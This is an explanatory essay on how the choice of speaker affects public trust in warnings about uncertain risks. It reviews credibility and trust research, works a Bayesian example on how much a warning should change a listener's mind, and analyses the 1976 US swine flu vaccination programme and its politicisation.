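# Who should tell the public about uncertain technological risks, and how the choice affects trust

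## What makes someone believable about an uncertain risk?

Risk communication is the exchange of information about possible harms between the people who study or manage a hazard and the people who may have to live with it. It covers everyday matters such as food labels and road safety, but it becomes much harder when the danger may never happen, as with a new virus that might not spread or a technology too new to have an accident record. The term itself is fairly new. At the end of the 1980s, a National Academies committee noted in *Improving Risk Communication* that many recent conferences, articles and books had the phrase in their titles, and complained that a popular idea of the subject raised unrealistic expectations of what such communication could achieve.

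Most people who hear about an uncertain danger cannot check the evidence, so they judge the speaker, who may be a minister, a government scientist, a university expert or a company. Credibility is how far an audience believes that the speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the mid-twentieth century, and risk researchers have since added ideas about care and shared values. However, the same speaker can deserve belief on one part of an announcement and have no special standing on another.

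### Findings, risk judgements and policy decisions

A finding is something somebody observed or measured. A risk judgement is an expert's estimate, based on findings, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A policy decision is a choice about what to do, based on costs and values as well as evidence.

In an invented example, a laboratory measures an industrial solvent in a town's well at 12 micrograms per litre, which is a finding. A toxicologist estimates that drinking the water for a lifetime would cause about one extra case of cancer per 50,000 people. This is a risk judgement, because it rests on assumptions about how much water people drink and how far results from high doses in animals apply to low doses in humans. The mayor then makes a policy decision to close the well, at a cost of £3 million. Another mayor with the same estimate might leave the well open and spend the money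 on a dangerous road junction.

Now suppose the mayor says on local radio that tests show the water is unsafe, so the well must close. The tests measured only a concentration. The word "unsafe" also includes the toxicologist's estimate and the mayor's own view of how much risk a town should accept, and listeners cannot separate the two. A resident who resents the cost now has a motive to attack the laboratory. If the toxicologist halves the estimate next year, the laboratory will look incompetent, even though its measurement has not changed. Something similar can happen nationally, as when President Gerald Ford himself announced a mass vaccination programme against swine flu in 1976.

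Measurement, estimation and choice can overlap. An analyst who counts expected deaths from a chemical plant must first choose a measure, such as deaths per million residents or deaths per tonne of product, and that choice can change how dangerous the plant looks. Still, a speaker can usually say which parts of an announcement were measured, which were estimated and which were chosen.

### Trust and trustworthiness

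Trust is willingness to rely on a speaker whose claims the audience cannot check. A speaker is trustworthy if they deserve that reliance, whatever the audience thinks. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has long insisted on this distinction, argues that more trust is a poor goal in itself, and that people should aim to place trust in those who deserve it and withhold it from those who don't.

How much people trust a speaker can easily differ from how trustworthy the speaker is. A popular official who has not read the data may be widely trusted, while a careful agency with an awkward spokesman gets very little trust. Nearly all of the research measures what audiences think of a speaker, so its findings about how to raise trust are not findings about how to make speakers more trustworthy. The same techniques may work just as well for a speaker who is wrong or lying.

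### Does the speaker know, and will the speaker say?

The classic experiment on credibility included an unproven technology among its topics. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on disputed questions. One asked whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, and another whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. The other two covered a steel shortage and television's effect on cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, both using essentially the same facts, and the experimenters varied the source named at the end. Some students read a submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Five days earlier, in what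 the students thought was a general opinion survey, 94% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

The main analysis used the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss took the share of cases in which a student moved towards an article's position and subtracted the share in which a student moved away. This net shift was 23.0% when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36% against zero. For the article on cinemas, the less credible source was slightly more persuasive. The source's credibility affected how many students accepted the conclusion but had little effect on how much they learned. They answered about 3.4 of four factual questions correctly after reading a credible source and 3.3 after reading a less credible one.

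Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the others had risen by 7.4, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the argument but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. It is doubtful how far this applies to public warnings, where news reports keep repeating the speaker's name. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where people recall the source whenever they think about the issue. They had no neutral source for comparison, so nobody can tell from their data whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it.

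High credibility does not always make a speaker more persuasive. In two experiments reported in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that it increased persuasion under some conditions, reduced it under others, and sometimes made no difference. They concluded that the audience's prior opinion was an important part of the explanation.

Hovland and Weiss used sources with good or bad general reputations. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken asked in 1978 what happens when an audience has a specific reason to suspect bias. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. Participants with no settled view read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk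 ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The experimenters varied what participants knew about his past ties, which were either to industry or to environmental groups, and about his listeners, who were either company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen dependent on tourism.

Information about the lawyer's past suggested that he might have a knowledge bias, meaning that he sincerely held a skewed view. Information about his listeners suggested that he might have a reporting bias, meaning that he knew better but told them what they wanted to hear. Participants discounted what he said when he took the position they expected. They thought him sincere if they expected it because of his past, but insincere if they expected it because his listeners favoured it. He persuaded more people when he took an unexpected position,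 because participants could then explain his speech only by the state of the river.

The two kinds of suspicion correspond to the two halves of credibility and need different responses. A promise to publish everything may reassure people who fear that a speaker is withholding information, but it does little to reassure those who think the speaker has heard only one side for twenty years.

The advantage of speaking against expectation may be limited. Wood cites an earlier experiment in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also suspected that the advantage would vanish if the speaker's position was very far from the audience's, because people would then refuse to believe that the facts had led the speaker to it. Manes (2019), in a dissertation on environmental risk, describes the research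 on speakers who break expectations as inconsistent.

One source of inconsistency may be the kind of interest at stake. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) asked 66 students at Ohio State University to judge the opening of an essay about who should receive a scholarship. The writer was a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. He argued for himself, for a rival finalist, for minority students as a group, or for the children of alumni. Readers found him more trustworthy when he argued for his rival than when he argued for himself. Arguing against his own group surprised readers but did not make him seem more trustworthy, probably because some of them thought it was fair and others thought it was disloyal. A scientist who criticises her own industry falls somewhere between these cases, since she risks both her own job and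 her colleagues' interests.

People may accept a warning that goes against the speaker's personal interest without much scrutiny, even when the reasoning behind it is poor. Petty and colleagues describe earlier work in which readers scrutinized a speaker less when he argued against his own interest. These readers became worse at telling his strong arguments from his weak ones, especially if they did not much enjoy thinking things through. In Petty and colleagues' own second experiment, however, readers scrutinized a speaker more when he went against his group's interest.

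A source's suspected bias still matters when the source is an expert. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments in which people valued used cars using estimates from a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or a neutral party, who knew either a lot or a little about cars. The source's bias affected people's valuations more when the source was an expert. This makes sense if people take an expert's estimate seriously and then correct it for the side the expert is on. It also suggests that an organisation suspected of bias gains less than it might hope from using a better-qualified spokesman.

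### Care and shared values

Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication*, tested six hypotheses against survey data and concluded that perceptions of credibility depend on three factors, which are knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care. Organisational researchers have settled on a similar list of ability, benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues proposed in 1995 that these explain most differences in perceived trustworthiness, according to CREST's *A-Z of Trust*, a glossary from a British centre for security research.

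Care matters separately from honesty because an expert can truthfully report the average risk to a population without ever asking about the families who live next to the plant. People who already like an organisation tend to rate it well on everything, so it is hard to tell from the surveys how much each component contributes. Peters and colleagues stressed the practical finding that defying a negative stereotype is key to improving trust and credibility. That fits the mayoral experiment, where the speaker gained by saying what nobody expected of him.

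Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) argue in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* that people trust those who hold similar "salient" values, those that seem to matter for the issue at hand, and that this trust makes a technology look more beneficial and less risky. They surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweeteners, and reported that this causal model explained the answers very well. However, a survey taken at one moment cannot establish the direction of cause. Someone who already likes nuclear power may conclude that the people who run it share her values.

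Relying on shared values also seems more reasonable for some announcements than for others. In the invented case of the well, a resident has little reason to ask whether the laboratory reporting a concentration shares her politics, but she has good reason to ask whether the mayor does, because the mayor is deciding how much of the town's money to spend on reducing a small cancer risk. When a speaker presents the measurement and the decision without separating them, her doubts about the mayor's values can lead her to doubt the laboratory's measurement too.

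All this work assumes that people rely on speakers because they lack knowledge of their own. In another 2000 paper, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the competence of authorities was associated with lower perceived risk only for hazards people felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 participants and 33 hazards. Their main analysis, which was preregistered, contradicted the original result. Further analyses, not fully specified in advance, suggested that a lack of personal control was a better explanation, and that people may rely on authorities when they can't do much about a danger themselves. This explanation is tentative, but it gives some reason to doubt that better-informed citizens will stop caring who is speaking.

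### How much should a warning change a listener's mind?

The idea that a speaker's motives affect the worth of a warning can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a warning it reads:

P(serious | warning) = P(serious) × P(warning | serious) ÷ [P(serious) × P(warning | serious) + P(harmless) × P(warning | harmless)]

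Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of newly reported hazards of some kind turn out to be serious, so 1,000 reports include 50 serious cases and 950 harmless ones. If a competent agency warns about 80% of the serious cases and 10% of the harmless ones, it issues 40 warnings about serious hazards and 95 about harmless ones. A listener who hears the agency warn should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the hazard is serious from 5% to about 30% (40 of 135).

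A speaker who gains from alarm, such as someone who sells protective equipment, might warn in 90% of serious cases and 60% of harmless ones. A manufacturer that loses sales by warning about its own product might do so in only 40% of serious cases and 2% of harmless ones.

| Speaker | Warns if serious | Warns if harmless | Chance of serious risk after a warning | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
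| Competent agency | 80% | 10% | about 30% | about 1% |
| Speaker who gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | about 7% | about 1% |
| Speaker who warns against its own interest | 40% | 2% | about 51% | about 3% |

The strength of a warning depends on the ratio between the source's warning rates when the danger is real and when it is not. That ratio is 8 for the agency, 1.5 for the equipment seller and 20 for the manufacturer. The seller catches the most real dangers, but his warnings are nearly worthless because he would probably have issued them even if there were no danger. The manufacturer's warnings are the most informative, but it stays quiet about most of the serious cases, so a listener who hears nothing from it should lower their estimate of the risk only from 5% to about 3%.

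Seventy per cent of the agency's warnings are false alarms, meaning that the hazard turns out to be harmless, even though the agency issues warnings in only one in ten harmless cases. When serious cases are rare, even a good speaker will raise many false alarms, however these may affect its reputation.

Warnings from several speakers can be stronger evidence than a warning from one. If the agency and the manufacturer reach their conclusions independently and both warn, the chance rises to about 89%. If both have read the same laboratory report, the second warning adds much less, and a listener who treats it as independent will be too alarmed.

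Listeners have to guess the warning rates used in this arithmetic, and their guesses may follow their politics. A voter who thinks the governing party invents crises may put a minister's ratio near 1, while a neighbour who supports that party puts it at 10. Both can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same broadcast and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Party loyalty can also lead people to reject a risk judgement because they dislike the policy that would follow from it. One proposed remedy is a speaker who shares the audience's politics. Carpenter and Cruz (2026) set out to test this with conservatives and climate policy in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*.

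The formula also leaves out shared values, and it includes a speaker's care only if that care changes how often the speaker warns. The result is a probability, which isn't enough to decide what to do. A 7% chance of a disaster may justify expensive precautions, while a 51% chance of a rash may not.

### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

The warning rates in the example stay fixed, but real listeners revise their opinion of a speaker as events unfold. The best-known claim about how they do so is the psychologist Paul Slovic's (1993) asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from people who reported that bad news about nuclear energy would lower their trust by far more than good news would raise it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the principle was part of his case that conflicts over hazards are a side effect of participatory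 democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

Even without a bias towards the negative, it would be sensible for an accident to lower trust more than a safe year raises it, though people do also seem to find bad news more believable than good. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that a well-run plant has an accident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%. An accident is ten times as likely at the careless plant, but a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant, because careless plants also get through most years without an accident. A listener who revises her opinion correctly would need about 24 accident-free years to make up for one accident.

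Later studies found the same pattern with other hazards. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events again affected trust more than positive ones. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, asked 393 student nurses about risks at work and obtained results consistent with this asymmetry. They also found that open communication about those risks was important in building trust.

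*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) found, however, that the principle is weaker for information about general policies than about concrete events, and weaker for hazards that people regard as less dangerous. The first result is what one would expect from the accident arithmetic. A single year without an accident is little evidence that a plant is safe, but a sound inspection policy affects safety in every later year, so good news about policy ought to count for more.

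Existing opinions also matter. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) presents two surveys, on the nuclear power industry and the food supply, in which people's response depended on their initial trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Bad news may therefore harm a trusted company less than a distrusted one, and a distrusted company may get little credit for good behaviour.

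"Bad news" also covers different kinds of failure. An authority can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, and the public may judge these failures differently. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) therefore used signal detection theory to sort decisions by whether the danger was real and whether anyone reacted to it. They ran two experiments on how trust changes after eight types of outcome.

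Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires, often about events the researchers made up. Attitudes over a period of years can look different. British media ran a series of damaging stories about biotechnology in the mid to late 1990s, and under the asymmetry principle, public trust in those who managed its risks should have fallen quickly and recovered slowly. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, an analysis of the Eurobarometer opinion surveys, shows that trust in the United Kingdom fell between 1996 and 1999 but rose sharply between 1999 and 2002. National averages cannot show how anyone reacted to a particular story, so the surveys do not refute Slovic's claim about single events, but they make it hard to argue that damaged trust must take a generation to return.

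## Why did the 1976 swine flu programme look political?

In March 1976 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for money to vaccinate every American against a new influenza virus, which had so far infected soldiers at one army camp. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but the expected epidemic never came. In December the government suspended the programme because some people had developed a paralysing illness after their injections.

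The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard. They interviewed as many of the participants as they could reach. They found that doctors, journalists and officials overwhelmingly remembered the programme as a fiasco, a disaster or a tragedy, and that outsiders had often thought it was party politics. Neustadt and Fineberg were convinced that it was not, and that Ford wanted to protect the public. But they wrote at the request of Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, who had by then replaced the scientist at the centre of the story.

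### One dead recruit and a deadline

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet an army doctor that the camp had an influenza epidemic. He won the bet. Most of the samples that could be identified contained A/Victoria, the influenza strain then circulating in people. A few contained something his laboratory could not identify, so he sent those to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. On 12 February the CDC's laboratory chief reported that four of the men, including the one who died, had swine flu.

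The men had probably caught it from one another rather than from pigs. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to such a virus, and its surface proteins differed so much from those of current strains that leading experts expected a pandemic. They also believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. But nobody could find the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. Neustadt and Fineberg give the total by March as one death, 13 illnesses and up to 500 infections inferred from blood tests. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, who was the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme there, put the infections at more than 200.

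The CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number at the meeting. They also did not separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Multiplying the two would have put the risk of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500 for an adviser who thought each chance was 2%, and at 1 in 25 for one who thought each was 20%.

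Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked his fellow advisers what evidence would make them stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. The advisers agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished production for the coming season. Sencer and Millar explain that if farmers now slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did, production could not restart for months. There was therefore a deadline for ordering vaccine but not for injecting it. In a memorandum of 13 March, however, Sencer treated the two as one "go or no go" choice. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter and recommended vaccinating the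 whole population, at a cost of $134 million. He thus sent the White House a finding (a new virus had passed between soldiers), a risk judgement and a policy decision as a single package. One official who discussed the memo with Ford thought of it as "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if the president refused.

### Three days at the White House

Ford was then fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. He first heard of the request on 15 March and held a full review on 22 March with his staff, the health secretary, David Mathews, and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper. They told him he had little to gain, because he would look like an alarmist and a spendthrift if no pandemic came, and people would say he had not done enough if one did. *Ford Announces*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on the decision, lists six problems that nobody raised with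 him, including side effects, liability insurance and disagreement among experts. Nobody warned him either that sponsoring the programme during a campaign might harm it.

Mathews told Ford that he need not make the announcement himself, and offered to do it for him. Cooper said later that he would have been glad to make it. Sencer wished they had let him take the budget request to a congressional committee and announce it there, but neither man suggested this to Ford at the time. Ford believed that making the announcement was his duty. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that getting 216 million people vaccinated "requires the imprimatur of the White House". His reasoning was not obviously wrong in 1976, and it can also support having elected officials announce other large public decisions.

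Before deciding, Ford wanted to meet scientists from outside the government. He had no science adviser, and Cooper would not give him a probability beyond once offering "one to 99". Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, also wanted the meeting, because he thought the scientists ought to commit themselves in public if the president was going to rely on them.

Ford announced the programme on Wednesday 24 March, the day after he unexpectedly lost the North Carolina primary to Reagan, so it could easily look like a bold gesture to follow a defeat. The defeat cannot have produced the plan, because the request had reached him eight days before the vote and he had called the scientists' meeting the day before it. Some of his aides may have been pleased that he would look decisive beside Reagan.

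James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, drew up the guest list with help from Cooper and, through him, Sencer. It included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, old enemies who had developed rival polio vaccines. Sabin had already indicated his support for the plan, so Cavanaugh reasoned that Salk would find any weakness in it. Alexander was not on the list because Cavanaugh had never heard of him and the people who had did not propose him. The White House invited no members of Congress, partly because Ford's aides thought that sharing the decision with the opposition would look "political" or "weak".

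In the Cabinet Room on the afternoon of 24 March, Sencer briefed the meeting and Salk strongly urged mass vaccination. Sabin and others spoke next. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, there was a long silence. He then offered to hear any doubts in private and waited a few minutes in the Oval Office before concluding that the scientists were unanimous.

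The experts in the Cabinet Room were less unanimous than they looked. One later regretted not telling the president to hold off vaccination until they were sure the threat was real. Most of those Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had thought the meeting was staged and the decision already made, and one said "we were used". Sencer had telephoned Reuel Stallones, a dean of public health, the night before to tell him when to speak. A show of hands in front of a president is also a poor measure of scientific opinion, because some experts may be unwilling to contradict him.

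Ford took Salk and Sabin straight to the press room. He said that no one knew how serious the threat could be, but that "we cannot afford to take a chance with the health of our nation". He asked for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States". His staff had worried that if he waited a day, the scientists' separate interviews would fill the news. But announcing the programme at once made it look even more as though he had decided before asking the scientists.

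Ford was honest about the uncertainty, but he did not say what evidence would lead him to change course. If the virus failed to appear, he would therefore find it hard to explain either continuing the programme or stopping it.

### What NBC and CBS heard

Two White House correspondents investigated whether the plan was political. John Cochran of NBC asked Ford's political advisers about it and found none who was enthusiastic. He concluded that the politicians felt compelled to do what the experts wanted.

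Robert Pierpoint of CBS telephoned the network's Atlanta bureau, where a reporter had been talking to specialists inside the CDC. They had told him privately that the evidence did not justify vaccinating the whole country, and called the plan "a crazy program", or something close to it. They supposed that Sencer was pushing it because of some "political" pressure from above. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that doctors often use that word for anything that isn't scientific, but in an election year Pierpoint took it to mean electoral politics. On the evening of Ford's announcement, he reported that some doctors and health officials thought the programme premature but were afraid to say so publicly because the president had endorsed it.

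Both men had good information. Cochran had learned that Ford's advisers expected the programme to hurt him politically, which was strong evidence that Ford was acting in good faith. But hardly anyone outside the White House knew this, and television viewers saw only a candidate promising to protect the nation. Pierpoint had learned that the scientific case was disputed and inferred an electoral motive. The inference was weak, because Sencer might have overstated the case out of sincere conviction. Years later, Fineberg told the radio programme On the Media that NBC's coverage had remained much more sympathetic to the government all year and CBS's much more critical.

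Some of the advisers were just as confused about who was pressing whom. After the 10 March meeting Sencer polled them by telephone and reported that all of them agreed with his plan. One adviser later remembered hearing that Congress would approve only an all-out programme, and another that the White House was insisting on vaccination. At least some of them therefore believed they were giving way to politicians, while the White House was relying on what it took to be their unanimous advice.

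Politicisation occurs when people come to judge a factual question by party or political interest. Here it seems to have begun inside the CDC, among people who could not otherwise explain their director's certainty. Ford's appearance gave CBS a more familiar explanation.

### Insurers, coincidences and a real side effect

The programme at first had support from both parties in Congress. Although Democrats controlled both houses, the funding passed by 354 votes to 12 in the House and 61 to 7 in the Senate, and Ford signed the bill on 15 April.

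Scientists were the first to object openly. At a CDC meeting with state health officials on 2 April, Goldfield said that vaccinating the population might be as dangerous as not doing so, and all three networks broadcast his views. A senior colleague told him that he had some good points but it was time to close ranks. In June, trials showed that single doses worked poorly in children. Sabin, who had stood beside Ford in March, argued for holding the vaccine in reserve and training local volunteers to give it quickly if the virus returned. Alexander made a similar case in public.

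Sencer replied, reasonably, that the vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and that air travellers could spread influenza across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate the population. Most of the advisers agreed with him. Any programme to vaccinate against a disease that may never arrive, such as the US smallpox programme of 2003, faces this difficulty, because waiting for proof of the danger may leave too little time to protect people.

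A few days later the manufacturers lost their insurance. In 1974 a court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a child who caught polio after receiving a vaccine, although experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause that case. With 200 million doses planned, insurers feared the cost of fighting huge numbers of baseless claims even more than the cost of losing some. The manufacturers refused to bottle the vaccine until somebody covered them. In July Ford told reporters that 25 or 30 of the top medical people in the field had recommended the programme unanimously. That fairly described the show of hands in March, but by July Sabin and Alexander had publicly argued for stockpiling.

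Congress showed little interest in helping insurers until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began to die of an unknown respiratory disease. Swine flu was suspected until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August. By then a bill was advancing through Congress, and after pressure from Ford it became law on 12 August. The law required anyone claiming harm from the vaccine to sue the federal government. Sencer and Millar complain that the manufacturers' demand had suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine, and that some journalists and others saw the Philadelphia scare as a government attempt to build support.

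Vaccination began on 1 October, about three months late. Ten days later three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died soon after receiving injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. The county stopped vaccinating and nine states followed. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Millar explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die shortly after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that officials should have given out these figures before the programme started. The CDC had expected such coincidences, but feared that mentioning them would discourage people from getting vaccinated. On 14 October Ford and his family received their injections on television.

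The next problem was linked to the vaccine. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal, after vaccination. More cases soon appeared. By January the CDC's figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times as likely, although the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

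Whether this risk was acceptable depended entirely on the threat from swine flu. Sencer's memo put the American death rate in 1918 at more than 400 per 100,000, about 8,000 times the estimated risk of dying from the syndrome after vaccination. If the 1918 virus had returned, almost anyone would have taken the injection. But nine months after Ford's announcement there was still no epidemic, and officials could not yet tell people how large the risk was. On 16 December Cooper, with Ford's agreement, announced that the government was suspending the programme.

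### A decision made in public

Califano took office in January 1977 and faced his own influenza decision within two weeks. A/Victoria flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the vaccine that could protect old and ill people against it was combined with swine flu vaccine. (Sencer and Millar write that he released a vaccine against A/Victoria alone, but Califano describes the combined vaccine in his introduction to the Harvard report.) He called a meeting for 7 February and invited experts from outside the influenza field as well as the CDC's usual advisers. Two prominent scientists chaired it, and the press and public could attend and comment. Califano had not wanted television cameras, but his press chief let a network crew stay after it set up without knowing this.

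The panel recommended releasing the combined vaccine for people at high risk, and Califano announced the next day that he would do so. He told reporters, "Everything I heard, you heard if you sat through the meeting." He had advised President Carter not to announce the decision himself. *The Washington Post* praised the openness of the process almost as warmly as the decision. *The New York Times*, whose editorials had attacked the swine flu programme throughout, also approved.

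Three days before the meeting, Califano's deputy had told Sencer privately that the department would replace him. The news leaked while Sencer was presenting the CDC's evidence, and many of his colleagues thought Califano had sacked him on the spot, in front of the cameras, to distance himself from the programme.

Califano was a political appointee, so the good reception suggests that a politician can announce a health decision without looking political if reporters have heard the same evidence. But his decision was far easier than Ford's. It concerned vulnerable people and a virus that was already making Americans ill, and the press might have welcomed it however he reached it.

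### A mistake by the president or by the scientist?

Sencer and Millar argue that people believed politics had driven the programme because "effective communication from scientifically qualified persons was lacking". In their view, Ford's meeting with the scientists, his press conference and the pictures of his vaccination were all mistakes, because a political figure who presents scientific information is likely to produce scepticism rather than enthusiasm. They regret that the CDC did not hold regular press briefings, and think those closest to the problem should speak to the public.

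Some of the people closest to the problem in 1976 were the CDC specialists who told CBS that the programme was unjustified. If they had briefed the press every week, as this remedy suggests, and spoken freely, the public would have heard about the disagreement much sooner. That might have been good, but it would not have produced the united scientific message that Sencer and Millar seem to have in mind.

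Neustadt and Fineberg also think Ford should not have been the programme's public face, and they find this so obvious that they barely argue for it. In their account, a president could make the programme visible, but one who was fighting for his party's nomination had no credibility to spare. Ford had to borrow it from respected individuals such as Salk and Cooper, and from the CDC. The CDC's credibility was valuable because, as a network science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg, it was almost the last federal agency that journalists still regarded as above suspicion after Watergate and Vietnam. If the programme went wrong, the agency would have less credibility left for its next warning.

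Neustadt and Fineberg put much of the blame for this on Sencer, who put the agency's reputation at risk without, as far as they could discover, considering the possible harm. They write that he acted as a "super-salesman". His advisers had privately thought a pandemic unlikely, but he reported it as a "strong possibility". When he presented the choice to his superiors, he left out Alexander's question and the option of making the vaccine first and deciding later whether to use it. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that he did not trust laymen to decide correctly if he laid out the uncertainties, so he tried to make them do what he thought right. They would have preferred him to act as a technician, giving elected politicians the evidence and letting them judge for themselves.

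In Sencer's defence, the budget office distrusted him, and he had reason to fear that it would block a second request. In 2006 he and Millar still maintained that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that he could have met both concerns with an automatic trigger that would start vaccination if a second outbreak of a stated size occurred.

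If Sencer was right, the public would have judged the programme as a health measure had he announced it himself. Neustadt and Fineberg's account implies that a respected scientist would have presented the same overstated consensus, perhaps more persuasively, and that the CDC would have taken even more of the blame when the pandemic did not arrive. Their account fits the events better, because CDC specialists were already objecting to Sencer's advocacy before Ford spoke publicly. However, Neustadt and Fineberg wrote with hindsight and relied on many anonymous interviews, while Sencer and Millar were defending their own work.

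### Who brought up 1918?

Accounts also differ on who frightened the White House. Sencer and Millar say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic in its presentation and compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. They say that a member of the health secretary's staff raised 1918 in a memo to a White House adviser.

Neustadt and Fineberg quote Sencer's memo, whose second "fact" was that the new virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 450,000 Americans. CDC officials had also mentioned 1918 at a press conference on 19 February, after which NBC showed old photographs of people in masks. On 15 March, after meeting Sencer, Mathews himself wrote to the budget director. He predicted that the 1918 virus would return and reported projections that it would kill a million Americans that year. He later gave Ford a new history of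 the 1918 pandemic.

Judging by the written evidence, the CDC introduced the comparison with 1918, although Sencer never claimed that the new virus would be as deadly. Mathews turned the comparison into a forecast. Within five days, the advisers' unspoken estimates of 2% to 20% had become a "strong possibility" and then a near certainty of mass death, even though no new cases of swine flu had appeared. This could happen without anyone lying, because each person left out some of the doubt that the previous one had felt or expressed. Family memories also influenced some of them, including Cooper, whose father, a doctor, had told him terrible stories about 1918.

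### How much did the speaker matter?

Ford's role is only one possible reason for the programme's bad reputation. Others are that no pandemic came, some people suffered a serious side effect, and the insurance dispute delayed the programme. If Ford's involvement had been enough to ruin the programme, support should have collapsed soon after 24 March. Neustadt and Fineberg's chronology includes several relevant figures.

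| Time in 1976 | What had just happened | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|
| April | Ford's announcement | 88% of newspaper editorial response favourable |
| May | Sabin suggested stockpiling | 66% favourable |
| Late August | New liability law | Just over half of Americans intended to be vaccinated |
| 4–12 October | Vaccination began | 57% intended to be vaccinated |
| Mid-October | Deaths in Pittsburgh | 2.4 million vaccinated in a week |
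| Second week of November | State programmes were under way | 6.4 million vaccinated in a week |
| Second week of December | Still no epidemic | 2.3 million vaccinated in a week |

The measures differ, and the weekly totals also depended on how much vaccine each state had. Even so, support did not collapse early on. Newspapers mostly welcomed the programme after Ford announced it, and more than half the population still intended to take part in early October, when he was campaigning for the presidency as his party's nominee. Nobody can say how many would have wanted the vaccine if Mathews or Sencer had announced it.

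The share of people who intended to be vaccinated fell gradually after the deaths in Pittsburgh. Guillain-Barré syndrome cannot explain much of the fall in vaccinations between November and early December, because the CDC did not issue its press release about the cases until 14 December. The absence of swine flu probably explains more. In a November poll, over half of the unvaccinated people in New York City thought the injection was unnecessary. After a man in Missouri, a thousand miles away, caught swine flu, New York City, New Jersey and Connecticut all reported that more people were coming forward to be vaccinated. His case seems to have raised demand, which the president's appeals had failed to do.

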